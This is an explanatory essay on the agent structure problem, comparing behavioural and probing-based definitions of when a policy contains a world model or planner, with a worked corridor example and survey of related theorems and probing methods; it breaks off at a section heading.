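# What it means for a policy to approximately contain a world model or a planner

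## The conjecture and the word it leaves undefined

The agent structure problem is an open question in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety theory that tries to define agents mathematically. The question is whether a system that reliably achieves goals across many environments must have a world model and a planner inside it. A world model predicts what the environment will do next, given its current state and an action. A planner takes a goal and uses predictions about the results of actions to choose a course of action. Nobody has proved in general that such a system must contain both, partly because "inside it" has no agreed definition. People disagree about how to apply the phrase even to very small systems.

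In this research, a policy is any system that receives observations, updates an internal state and outputs actions, regardless of how it works inside. Its behaviour is its actions as a function of its observations, and its internals are its stored parameters and changing internal states. *Behavior versus structure*, by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, illustrates the difference with the expressions x + x and 2x, which are the same function because they give the same output for every input, but are different instructions for computing it. Similarly, quicksort and bubble sort both put a list in order but use different steps. Every computable function can be computed by infinitely many programs, so behaviour alone never fully determines the internals. The conjecture is that good enough behaviour in a wide enough variety of situations narrows the possible internals to those that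 contain a world model and a planner.

The group cares about the answer because tests only sample behaviour. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* argues that if the conjecture is true, an observer could bound how agent-like a system is from its performance alone, for instance from a machine-learning system's training loss. If the conjecture is false, highly capable systems can exist without being agents at all, and Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous. That expectation assumes that danger comes from structure that carries over to new situations, because two policies do the same harm on inputs where they act alike, whatever is inside them.

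### From a question to something close to a conjecture

An early version of the idea is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970), which people usually quote as saying that whatever controls a system must be a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) disputes that reading. It argues that under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows that an agent that minimizes the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy, and that a deterministic policy is poor evidence of a model. The classical representation theorems of decision theory have a similar limit. They show that an agent whose choices obey certain axioms behaves as if it maximized expected utility, but they don't establish what happens inside the agent.

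Scott Garrabrant gave the question its current form in 2019, when he asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. In 2022 Thomas Kwa offered a $5,000 bounty for a precise theorem, and John Wentworth described the kind of theorem he would accept in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. The premise would be that a system steers distant parts of the world into a small fraction of their possible states. The desired conclusion is that the system very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with probability approaching 1 as model size or optimization power grows.

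In the comments under Wentworth's post, Alex Flint gave two counterexamples to the premise: a nuclear bomb, which drives everything around it into a particular condition, and a virus that leaves a whole population coughing. Neither has a planner. Adam Jermyn replied that the bomb does the same thing whatever its surroundings, and that a virus which does not evolve stops succeeding once immune systems adapt. Wentworth had meant the premise to require robust steering, and he added the missing word after another commenter pointed out the gap. A proof that a system merely acts as if it had a model would not win Wentworth's prize, because he wants the model to be a distinct part with a narrow interface to the rest of the system. A disproof must work in every framework that could plausibly describe the real world, while a proof needs to work in only one.

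Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) is the fullest attempt to state the conjecture formally. It came out of a part-time project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, in early 2024. Altair calls the result a loose formalism and deliberately leaves large gaps in it.

It starts with two coupled machines. The environment has a state s and the policy has a state m, its memory. Both exchange symbols from the alphabet {0, 1}. At each timestep the environment emits an observation obs(s), the policy updates its memory and emits an action, and the environment updates in turn. If F is the environment's update rule and G the policy's, one full cycle takes the environment from s to

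s′ = F(s, act(G(m, obs(s)))).

Altair then takes a class of environments, ENV, and a class of policies, POL, and runs every policy in every environment. The environments have to be diverse. If they were all mazes without loops that the policy had to escape, the rule "keep to the left wall" would always succeed, and nobody would call that rule an agent. A function perf(π, t) scores how well policy π does across all the environments by timestep t. Here t counts environment steps, and the policy can compute for any length of time between them. Discarding the policies that score below some level r leaves a smaller class.

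Look-up tables can survive this filter. A look-up table lists every possible sequence of observations with an action beside it, and for any policy that performs well there could be a table that performs identically. Altair's remedy is a cap on description length. With binary observations there are 2^t sequences of length t, so a table's length grows exponentially with the running time, while a program that computes the same actions can stay short. Adding the cap n gives

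POL(t, r, n) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n}.

Altair requires the cap n to be at least the length of a policy that really is an agent, because nothing competent would fit under a tighter cap. Clever encoding does not get a lookup table under the cap, since, as *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) points out, even a table with maximally efficient coding grows with its number of entries. One commenter there asked about a program that first computes some simple function of its input and then looks up the answer. The reply conceded that there is a spectrum from efficient to inefficient programs, but maintained that a table differs structurally from a program that computes the function, because only the table has an identifiable row for each particular input.

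The performance threshold needs a repair too. By timestep t only 2^t action sequences are possible, so only finitely many scores are, and a threshold that rises without end eventually removes every policy. Altair therefore replaces r with δ, the gap between a policy's performance and the ideal. The last ingredient is a function struct that assigns each policy a degree of agent structure between 0 and 1. An ideal agent gets 1 and a look-up table perhaps gets 0. The theorem Altair would like to have is a lower bound,

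struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n) for every π in POL(t, δ, n).

The bound is trivially true if ε is 1 everywhere. To be useful, it needs ε to shrink towards zero as the running time grows and the performance gap δ closes. (The post writes the limit with δ going to infinity, but it defines δ as a shortfall, so the sensible reading is that δ goes to zero.) Altair acknowledges that ε may not shrink this way, because some family of policies might reach perfect performance with no agent structure at all.

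He also says that this is "still not a conjecture", since most of the objects in it have only a type. The most important missing definition is that of struct, which takes a policy and returns a number between 0 and 1, with no rule for computing it. Later theorems do not supply one. Several recover a model of the environment from the choices of a sufficiently competent policy, so they concern its behaviour. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that if a policy has low average regret on suitable prediction tasks, its memory must keep apart the situations that those tasks distinguish. Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that a policy must draw distinctions its goals never test. Keeping situations apart is a weaker property than having a part that predicts, let alone one that plans.

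### Why the match can only be approximate

In *World model*, Dovetail rejects defining struct as an exact match between something in the policy and the environment. An isomorphism, a one-to-one correspondence that preserves how states change, would require the policy to contain a perfect copy of the world. A homomorphism may merge many states of the world into one, but the merged states must still follow the dynamics without error, and Dovetail finds that usually too strict as well. To mirror K distinguishable states of the environment exactly, a policy needs at least K distinguishable states of its own, which is a problem because a policy inside the environment is only a part of it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists this among the basic obstacles to a theory of real agents, which must rely on models that fit inside the thing they model.

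So a definition needs some allowance for error. Dovetail suggests either a number ε or a partial ordering, the latter for cases where two models' errors can't be compared. For example, suppose the true probabilities of two events are 0.8 and 0.6. One model assigns them 0.8 and 0.5, and another assigns 0.7 and 0.6. Each model gets one probability right and is off by 0.1 on the other, so ranking them requires deciding which probability matters more.

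The boundaries are no clearer than the contents. In *Agent*, Dovetail concedes that the line between an agent and its surroundings may be fuzzy and that the agent's world model may be mixed up with its planning strategy. Wentworth asks for separate parts, but he requires only that the information leaking across the boundary be approximately zero, because cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in a brain's world model. Dovetail proposes defining an ideal agent first and then measuring how far a given system is from it. That seems reasonable, but measuring the distance requires a way to match the parts of a messy system to the parts of the ideal one, and most of the difficulty is in choosing how to match them.

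### A corridor and four policies

A small example, adapted from an environment in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), makes the disagreements easier to see. A policy starts at the centre of a corridor with five positions and can move left or right. A move left succeeds with probability 0.8 and a move right with probability 0.6. After a failed move, the policy stays where it was. A successful move off either end returns it to the centre.

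The goal is to reach either end and then return to the centre on the next step. Failed moves on the way out only cause delay, so a policy that always moves left is certain to reach the left end. The return must succeed on the first try, so this policy achieves the goal with probability 0.8, while always moving right achieves it with probability 0.6. No policy that starts from the centre does better than 0.8.

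Cifuentes measures competence by how far a policy falls short of the best possible chance of success. A policy is δ-optimal for a set of goals if, for every goal and starting state, it achieves at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. The smallest such δ is the policy's failure rate. On this goal, starting from the centre, always moving right has a failure rate of 0.25, since its success probability of 0.6 is three quarters of the best possible 0.8. Altair varies the environment under a fixed measure of success, whereas Cifuentes keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal, which the policy receives as an input. In both set-ups, the variety makes the requirement hard to meet by luck.

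Now take four policies that choose the same actions for every goal on some finite list and every history up to some finite length.

The planner policy stores two numbers, 0.8 and 0.6, and a procedure. Given the goal above, it computes the chance of success by each route, compares them and goes left. It can do the same for goals that nobody foresaw. Suppose that if it first moves left, it must then make three straight returns from the left end without a miss, and if it first moves right, it must make one straight return from the right end. It computes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 for the left, compares that with 0.6 for the right, and goes right. If the left task required two returns instead of three, the chance of success there would be 0.64, and the policy would go left.

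The table policy stores only actions. It has an entry, "left" or "right", for each goal on its list and each history, and it doesn't contain the probabilities 0.8 and 0.6. Every move either succeeds or fails, so a policy that always moves left can meet 2^20 different histories in twenty moves, which means a little over a million entries for one goal. For the goal of reaching an end and returning, all those entries are "left", and a single line of code could replace them. That line is the shortest policy for the goal and contains no model, so a cap on description length doesn't help the conjecture when there are so few goals. The hope is that, for a long and varied list of goals, the shortest program would store the two probabilities and calculate actions from them.

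The entangled policy follows a construction that Flint gave in the same comments. It starts with some plan and adjusts it over repeated rounds. Each round draws several candidate world models at random, scores each by how well it fits the evidence, and shifts the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it if that candidate were correct, in proportion to the candidate's score. In the corridor, the plan can be a single number q, the probability of committing to the left-hand route, and a candidate is a pair (a, b) of guesses at the two routes' success probabilities. If the candidate is correct, the plan succeeds with probability qa + (1 − q)b. This rises with q at the rate a − b, so the adjustment raises q if a is larger and lowers it if b is larger.

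Suppose the record of past moves shows 8 successes in 10 tries to the left and 6 in 10 to the right. The candidate (0.8, 0.6) makes that record about 8.6 times as probable as (0.5, 0.7). The first candidate pushes q up by 0.2 units and the second pushes it down by 0.2, but the first push has about 8.6 times the weight. Over many rounds q climbs to 1, and from then on the policy goes left like the others. The loop discards each candidate after use and keeps only q and the record of past moves. Flint argues that someone who searched the memory would therefore never find a world model that represents the policy's overall beliefs.

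Flint concedes that the method generally needs more computation, and it matches the planner only once it has converged. Convergence is also less obvious for more complicated plans than for a single number. He suggests that the interesting theorem would show that the most computationally efficient version has to separate modelling from planning. Altair's filters do not select for computational efficiency. The loop is a short program, and t is measured in environment steps, so the filters do not penalize the entangled policy for extra computation between steps.

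The idle-model policy is the table policy with the numbers 0.8 and 0.6, correctly labelled, added to its memory. No instruction ever reads them, so the policy still takes its actions from the table.

### What a definition should say of them

The planner policy is the easy case, so a definition is useful for the conjecture only if the policy contains both a world model and a planner under that definition.

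The usual verdict on the table policy is that it contains neither a world model nor a planner, and Altair's tentative score of 0 reflects this. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) supports a contrary intuition. It argues that a look-up table would be infeasible in any complex setting, so a system that chooses well across a wide range of circumstances must in effect carry a world model. That is a good reason to expect few tables among real systems, but it doesn't settle what to say about a table that does exist, as one easily can in a corridor of five positions. Another argument is that the table's entries, over a rich enough list of goals, would closely constrain the two probabilities. Anyone who thinks a policy contains whatever its choices reveal then has to credit the table as fully as the planner. It may also matter that somebody had to fill in the table. If a planner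 computed the entries beforehand, there was a planner in the table's history, even though there is none in its internals.

People are more evenly divided over the entangled policy. No stored item is its model, so on a strict view it doesn't contain one. But the loop does briefly contain models, most of them bad, and a rule for scoring them against evidence. Over many rounds, the weighted pushes add up to move the plan just as a proper average over beliefs would. A commenter, Q Home, pressed Flint on whether finding the good candidates still requires modelling apart from planning. In the corridor version, the scoring rule is indeed a separate, identifiable step. It seems wrong to give this policy the same score as the table, but it is hard to say what scale would place it between the table and the planner.

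Whether the idle-model policy contains a world model depends on what the definition is for. If the aim is to describe what information the system holds, it does, because an accurate model is stored there. But that model doesn't help explain why the system succeeds, since deleting it would change no action. The conjecture is about what success requires, which favours counting a model only if it affects the policy's actions. If the idle model counted, anyone could turn a table into a policy that contains a world model by pasting two numbers into its memory. Even then the policy would have no planner, so a definition has to assess the world model and the planner separately.

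## First view: the policy contains whatever model its behaviour reveals

The simplest way to define containment is to ignore the policy's internals. A policy then contains a world model if its choices reveal how the environment works. More exactly, it contains a model with error ε if some fixed procedure can recover every transition probability to within ε, using only the policy's choices in response to various goals. A transition probability is the chance that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. In the corridor, for example, a move left from the centre succeeds with probability 0.8.

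This definition has several advantages. It allows for imperfect models, since ε can be any size, and it doesn't require deciding where the model stops and the rest of the policy starts. It also compares the recovered model with the real environment, whereas representation theorems fit beliefs and preferences to an agent's choices whether or not the beliefs are true. *General agents contain world models* gives the example of a policy that picks its actions at random. One could attribute a world model and a utility function to this policy, but that would hardly show that acting at random requires a world model. The best argument for the definition is a theorem in the same paper that links it to competence.

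### The theorem

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that stay fixed over time. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the policy must observe the state fully. The policy is goal-conditioned, meaning its inputs are a goal and the history so far. It is also deterministic, so the same goal and history always produce the same action.

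Goals consist of requirements. Each requirement specifies a set of acceptable states and actions and when one of them must occur: now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can combine requirements in sequence and join alternatives with "or". Its depth is the number of requirements in its longest sequence. For example, the corridor goal of reaching either end and then returning to the centre on the next step has depth 2.

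Suppose the policy's failure rate is at most δ on every goal of depth n or less, where n is greater than 1. Then its choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06. If δ rises to 0.9, so that the policy may achieve goals only a tenth as often as the best policy could, the bound rises to about 0.18. Increasing the goal depth n to 10,001 then lowers the bound to about 0.018. For any failure rate δ below 1, the recovered model therefore becomes as accurate as one likes if the goals are deep enough.

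The bound is less informative for rare events. For P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. A fairly good policy may therefore reveal nothing about whether such a transition is possible.

### Reading a probability from a switch point

The proof uses goals that force the policy to choose between two bets. Suppose the policy makes an opening move and then attempts ten times to move left from the centre of the corridor. Opening with a move left is a bet that at most k of the ten attempts will succeed, and opening with a move right is a bet that more than k will. The policy achieves the goal if it wins the bet it chose.

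The opening move only commits the policy to one of the bets. After each attempt, the policy has to return to the centre. It can always do so eventually, and the goal sets no time limit, so returning doesn't affect its chance of success. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 whatever the policy does in between, so the only choice that matters is which bet to take. The binomial distribution gives the chance of winning each bet.

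| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | right |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | right |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | left |

An optimal policy switches from right to left at k = 8, which gives an estimated transition probability of 8/10, or 0.8. In general, an optimal policy switches at the median number of successes. Dividing the median by the number of attempts gives an estimate of the transition probability because the median is within one of the mean. A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, because the opening move is one requirement and each attempt adds two. A goal with fifty attempts has depth 101.

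A policy with failure rate δ can take the worse bet only if that bet's chance of winning is at least (1 − δ) times the chance of the better one. With δ = 0.1, none of the choices in the table is close enough to allow a mistake, so the policy still switches at 8. With δ = 0.5, the policy may still open with a move right at k = 8, because 0.38 is about 60% of 0.62, so it may switch at 8 or 9. With δ = 0.9, it may switch anywhere from 6 to 10, which gives estimates from 0.6 to 1. The theorem's formula is quite loose here, since it allows an error of 0.4. As the number of attempts grows, the spread of likely results shrinks as a fraction of the total, and the estimate improves.

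The procedure uses only the policy's first action for each goal. With fifty attempts, it needs about fifty goals for each transition, or about six if the search halves the range each time. The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only these few.

### An experiment, and agents that need no model

The paper also reports an experiment in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The researchers trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then applied a simplified version of the procedure to the agents, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures.

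For the agents with the most training, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 200, and deeper goals brought no further improvement. Agents that could handle deeper goals also yielded better models. The average error fell roughly as n to the power −1/2, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing about them. The procedure still worked, so good average performance may be enough in simple environments.

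However, these agents already had explicit world models. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and planned with the estimates. The experiment therefore tests whether the procedure can extract a model from behaviour alone, not whether an agent built without a model acquires one. Training on 10,000 random steps gave each agent about 100 observations of each of the 100 combinations of state and action, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations leaves an average error of about 0.03. The procedure's error levelled off at 0.031, so it probably recovered the agents' own models almost perfectly, mistakes included. The paper also shows, as a theorem, that the procedure returns a policy's own model if the policy has a low failure rate according to that model.

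A second theorem covers myopic agents, which pursue only goals that succeed or fail on their next action. The behaviour of even an optimal myopic agent reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. For example, if the goal is to be one position left of the centre after the next move, an optimal policy moves left whether the chance of success is 0.8 or 0.08. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal for every one-step goal, so no pattern of choices rules out any value between 0 and 1 for a given transition probability.

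The paper concludes that myopic agents don't need a world model, which seems right. But on this view, an optimal myopic agent would contain no world model even if it had an accurate simulator inside it and consulted it before every move, because its choices would reveal none. The paper acknowledges a similar gap for agents that know their environment well but plan badly. Their failure rate may be too high for the theorem to apply, and a method that examines their internals might find knowledge that the procedure misses.

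### Random choices, hidden states and fewer goals

Cifuentes removes two of the theorem's assumptions. The first is that the policy is deterministic. A policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between two bets wins with probability 0.5, which is at least half of the best possible chance. Its failure rate is at most 0.5 on every such goal, although its choices reveal nothing. The extension to random policies therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5, and its bound is weaker. For P = 0.8, fifty attempts and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10, compared with 0.06 for a deterministic policy.

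The second assumption is that the policy observes the state fully. Cifuentes proves that the bound for random policies holds without this assumption, even if every state looks the same to the policy. Such a policy would seem to have little use for a model, but the bound holds because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. A blind policy can wander at random until it happens to reach the right state and take the right action, so its only real decision is still the opening bet. To bet well for every k, it must act in accordance with the true probabilities.

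Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this set-up. A policy may achieve such a goal without being able to detect that it has. If the goals were defined over observations instead, a policy that receives the same observation in every state could be optimal while containing no information about the transitions. A penalty for delay might also make the result false. So the theorem extends to hidden states, but only for a rather artificial kind of competence.

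Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals. The original bets on fifty attempts list every acceptable order of successes and failures, a total of 2^50 sequences across the two bets. Goals with two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough. In the corridor, an optimal policy bets on seven successful moves left in a row (probability 0.21) over one failure (0.20), but it bets on one failure over eight successes (0.17). The success probability p therefore satisfies p^7 ≥ 1 − p and p^8 ≤ 1 − p, so it lies between 0.797 and 0.812. For policies with a failure rate below 0.5, the error of this method shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

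### Changed environments instead of changed goals

An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), varies the environment and keeps the objective fixed. It considers a policy that must make a good decision after someone has altered the environment, given a description of the alteration but no chance to retrain. Each alteration changes the value of a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing it or shifting it by a set amount. The policy must also handle random mixtures of these alterations.

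For example, suppose most patients on a ward have a disease associated with fever, and a policy diagnoses them by temperature. It then learns that all of them have taken a drug that removes fever. If the disease causes the fever, most patients still have the disease, so the policy should diagnose it in everyone. If the fever causes the disease, the drug prevents the disease, so the policy should diagnose it in nobody. The policy's diagnosis therefore shows which way the causation runs. No amount of data on how fever and disease occur together without the drug could settle this without further assumptions.

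Richens and Everitt prove that if a policy is optimal under all such alterations, its decisions determine both the causal relations and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the objective. The only exceptions are environments with finely tuned probabilities. Like that of the later theorem, the proof works by finding the point at which the policy's decision switches, here as the proportions of a mixture change. If the policy is slightly worse than optimal, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may disappear from the recovered model. The result covers only tasks, such as diagnosis or classification, in which the decision doesn't affect the relevant parts of the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to others.

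The two results recover different models. *General agents contain world models* points out that the transition probabilities do not generally settle the causal order of two variables that change in the same step. A policy can therefore be optimal for every goal in one environment without revealing that order, but a policy that adapts to every alteration must reveal it. So on this view, which model a policy contains depends on which parts of its behaviour one counts.

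### Same behaviour, same verdict

The main objection is that the definition can't distinguish policies that behave alike. Before these theorems appeared, Wentworth explained how he would judge proposed solutions to the agent structure problem, and the theorems would fail by his standards. He gives no credit for results that show behavioural equivalence, and cites the coherence theorems of decision theory and the good regulator theorem as examples. He also rejects frameworks that have no hidden state or can handle only a modest number of states. Cifuentes partly deals with hidden states. The number of states is a harder problem, because the procedure examines one transition at a time. The environment in the experiment had 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and that number grows with the square of the number of states.

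Defenders of the behavioural definition can reply that ignoring the internals is useful. The theorem holds for any architecture and training method. The procedure works even when a developer keeps a system's parameters private, and it is the same for every policy and environment, so nobody can tailor it to find a model in a particular case. However one uses the word "contain", the theorem also implies that if nobody can learn the dynamics of an environment, no training method can produce a policy that reliably achieves deep goals there, because one could recover the dynamics from such a policy's behaviour.

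These are good reasons to value the theorem, but they don't answer Wentworth's question, and the paper doesn't claim to answer it. The paper states that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the policy uses the model for planning or anything else. Because behaviour depends on the internals, the internals determine whatever the behaviour determines, but this is equally true of a look-up table.

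The same problem arises for any theorem whose premise is only about a policy's behaviour and whose conclusion is that the policy has a certain internal structure. If a policy satisfies the premise, so does a table that copies its behaviour. The theorem therefore implies that the table has the same structure. If the table doesn't have that structure, the theorem is false.

In the corridor, a finite table can still satisfy the theorem's premise on goals with no time limit, even though it eventually runs out of entries. Failed moves only cause delay there, so a longer table makes the chance of running out before reaching the goal as small as one likes, and the theorem tolerates a small failure rate. A premise about behaviour therefore can't separate the planner, table, entangled and idle-model policies on the goals where they agree. A conclusion about a policy's structure needs a second premise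 about which policies are candidates.

### Adding a premise about length

A cap on description length, which Altair's formalism includes, is one such premise. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates how much the cap excludes. Even a compressed table needs an identifiable entry for every input and output. If the table has m entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and one of them appears nᵢ times, the best code uses log₂(m/nᵢ) bits for each appearance. The whole table then takes at least m × H bits, where H, the entropy of the entries, is the average number of bits per entry under that code.

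In the post's example, a program of a million bits seems to compute a function that adds a thousand zeros to the end of its input. If all the inputs and outputs are different, about 31,500 correct answers are enough to show that the program isn't a look-up table, because a table with that many rows wouldn't fit. In the corridor, the table for always moving left through twenty moves has about a million rows, and by the formula it needs at least 23 million bits. If we know that a policy's program is shorter than this, we can rule out that table.

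The argument is sound, but it depends on a fact about the internals, the program's length, and it can exclude only the table. The post calls the result a very weak selection theorem. The planner policy and the entangled policy are both short, so a cap on length doesn't separate them, and it doesn't always exclude the table either. According to the post, a table can be shorter than the program it replaces when there are few inputs. The fifty bets on moves left and the fifty on moves right need only a hundred opening moves, and by the same formula, a table of those could take less than a thousand bits. A cap loose enough to allow a planner would probably allow that table too.

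The cap has more effect when there are many goals. Cifuentes counts on the order of 2^(2^(n × states × actions)) goals of depth n. The corridor has five states and two actions, so it has around 2^(2^30) goals of depth 3, a number with more than 300 million digits. No physical table could give each goal its own row. If the theorem's premise is taken literally, any realistic cap on size therefore rules out plain look-up tables, though it might allow a program that first simplifies the goal and then looks up the answer.

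Structure matters even when two programs have behaved the same in every test so far, because it helps to predict behaviour that nobody has tested yet. In the comments under *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a sceptic asked what difference it makes whether a program computes a function or looks it up. The post's author agreed that it makes little difference if the two programs give the same output for every possible input. But a system that can receive more inputs than it could store must eventually meet one that a lookup table has no entry for, and on that input the two programs will give different outputs.

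### The verdict on the four policies

Suppose the goals on which the four policies agree include the bets on fifty attempts at each kind of move. All four then make the same opening moves. If those moves are optimal, the switches come at 40 and 30, and the procedure returns exactly 0.8 and 0.6. On the first view, the four policies therefore contain the same world model, with the same error.

This verdict applies to both the table policy and the idle-model policy because of their table entries. The two numbers in the idle-model policy's memory are irrelevant, so changing them to 0.1 and 0.9 would not affect the verdict. The entangled policy fully counts as containing the model once it has converged.

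If the list contained only the original goal of reaching an end and returning, the choice of left would show only that a move left is at least as likely to succeed as a move right. Judged on that list alone, none of the four policies would contain more than this comparison, not even the planner policy, which stores both numbers. On the first view, only the planner policy's behaviour on goals outside the list, where the table has no entries, could show that it contains more. The theorem doesn't establish whether any of the four contains a planner, because the procedure recovers transition probabilities, not how the policy arrived at its choices.

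## Second view: a simple decoder can read the model from internal states

The four test policies behave alike, so telling them apart requires looking inside them. A standard way to do this with neural networks is called probing. Researchers run a network on many inputs and record its activations, the numbers its units compute for each input. They label each set of activations with a fact about the environment, such as whether a certain square of a game board is occupied. Then they train a small function, called a decoder or probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the decoder also predicts well on inputs it wasn't trained on, they count this as evidence that the network represents the fact.

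Let M be the policy's internal states, Y a fact about the environment, and V a class of permitted decoders. V could be the set of linear functions, which multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. On the second view, the policy contains Y with error ε, relative to V, if some decoder in V predicts Y from M with an average error of at most ε on new cases.

This view can detect knowledge that doesn't show in a policy's behaviour, such as the simulator inside a myopic agent. Like the first view, it allows for imperfect models. It also doesn't require locating the model within the policy, because the decoder may use all the activations at once.

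### Information that a limited decoder can use

Average error can mislead when one answer is very common. If a square is empty 95% of the time, a decoder that ignores the activations and always answers "empty" is right 95% of the time. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that corrects for this. Each decoder f in V outputs a probability for every possible value of Y, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. Write H_V(Y | M) for the lowest average loss that any decoder in V achieves when it sees M, and H_V(Y) for the lowest it achieves when it sees nothing. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

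I_V(M → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | M).

Suppose a policy's memory holds the results of two fair coin tosses, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The two results together determine Y, so an unrestricted decoder extracts one bit of information about Y. A decoder that turns a weighted sum of the two results into a probability extracts none, because neither toss alone helps predict Y and the best such decoder always answers 50%. If the policy compares the tosses and stores the answer, the same kind of simple decoder extracts the full bit.

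Ordinary mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, is one bit in both cases. No computation on M can increase this mutual information (the data-processing inequality). Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text but is nearly useless to a reader without the key. They conclude that computation can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes this more cautiously, saying that the inequality still holds and that processing only makes existing information easier to use.

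If V includes every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V consists of linear decoders with a fixed Gaussian error, V-information is proportional to R², which many probing studies report and which measures the share of the variation in Y that the decoder explains. V-information is easier to estimate than mutual information. For a class V of limited complexity, the bound on the estimate's error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. But V must be chosen beforehand, and people disagree about which decoders to allow.

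### What counts as a simple decoder

A powerful decoder might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained decoders to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language network ELMo. Then they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of decoder on these labels. They reasoned that the network could not have represented random labels, so a decoder could succeed only by memorizing them. They call a decoder's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones its selectivity.

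| Decoder | Accuracy on real labels (%) | Accuracy on random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large decoder gains 0.1 points on the real labels and over 20 on the random ones, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo.

Researchers still use the test. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probing, and recent studies adapt the random labels to rule out specific shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a decoder that predicts success from a hidden state could score well by inferring the state's position in the text and predicting the success rate for that position. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the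 same position. All 50 of its main decoders did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels. On a task that requires tracking whether a count is odd or even, the control decoders stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real ones reached at least 99.97%.

However, selectivity depends on the network as well as the decoder. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the random-label task on a network with random parameters, and accuracy dropped substantially. A decoder has to recognize a word before it can recall the word's random label, and words are easier to recognize from some activations than from others.

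Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, directly measure how hard it is to decode the labels from the activations. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can send a decoder and then the corrections Bob needs where it is wrong, and the total length counts both. In another version, she sends a small block of labels, both train the same decoder on it, and she uses that decoder to compress the next block. They repeat this with more and more data, so the message is short if the decoder learns from little data.

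Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context. Their decoder was 93.7% accurate on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random labels. Judged by accuracy, the layer represents the random labels better, but they took 267,000 bits to send, while the real ones took 163,000. At the top layer, the decoder was 97.3% accurate on the real labels, which took 103,000 bits, and 89.4% accurate on the random ones, which took 612,000. A definition based on description length would not need a sharp line between simple and complex decoders. Alice and Bob still have to agree beforehand on the decoder's form, but the lengths changed little across the ten forms Voita and Titov tried.

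Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple decoders. They see the purpose of probing as estimating the mutual information between the activations and the labels. Apart from sampling error, every decoder's estimate is too low, so the most accurate decoder gives the best estimate, however complex it is. They also ask why a definition should penalize memorization, since people learn words partly by memorizing them.

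Their argument undermines probing. A network computes its activations from its input. If different sentences always produce different activations, as is very likely, someone with unlimited computing power could reconstruct the sentence from the activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, and a perfect decoder would reveal only facts about the language, not about the network. Similarly, a policy that merely records its observations would contain all the information about its environment that those observations contain.

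In practice, no decoder is perfect. Pimentel and colleagues compared the activations of BERT, another language network, with a fixed list of numbers for each word. In theory, BERT's activations can't contain less information than the list, because they determine the word. But for parts of speech, the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. They attribute this to the difficulty of training decoders with limited data, and recommend that researchers find a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract. V-information and description length are two attempts at one. The second view needs a restriction on ease of extraction, because otherwise whether a policy contains a model would depend only on what the policy has observed and kept.

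### A board inside a network that saw only moves

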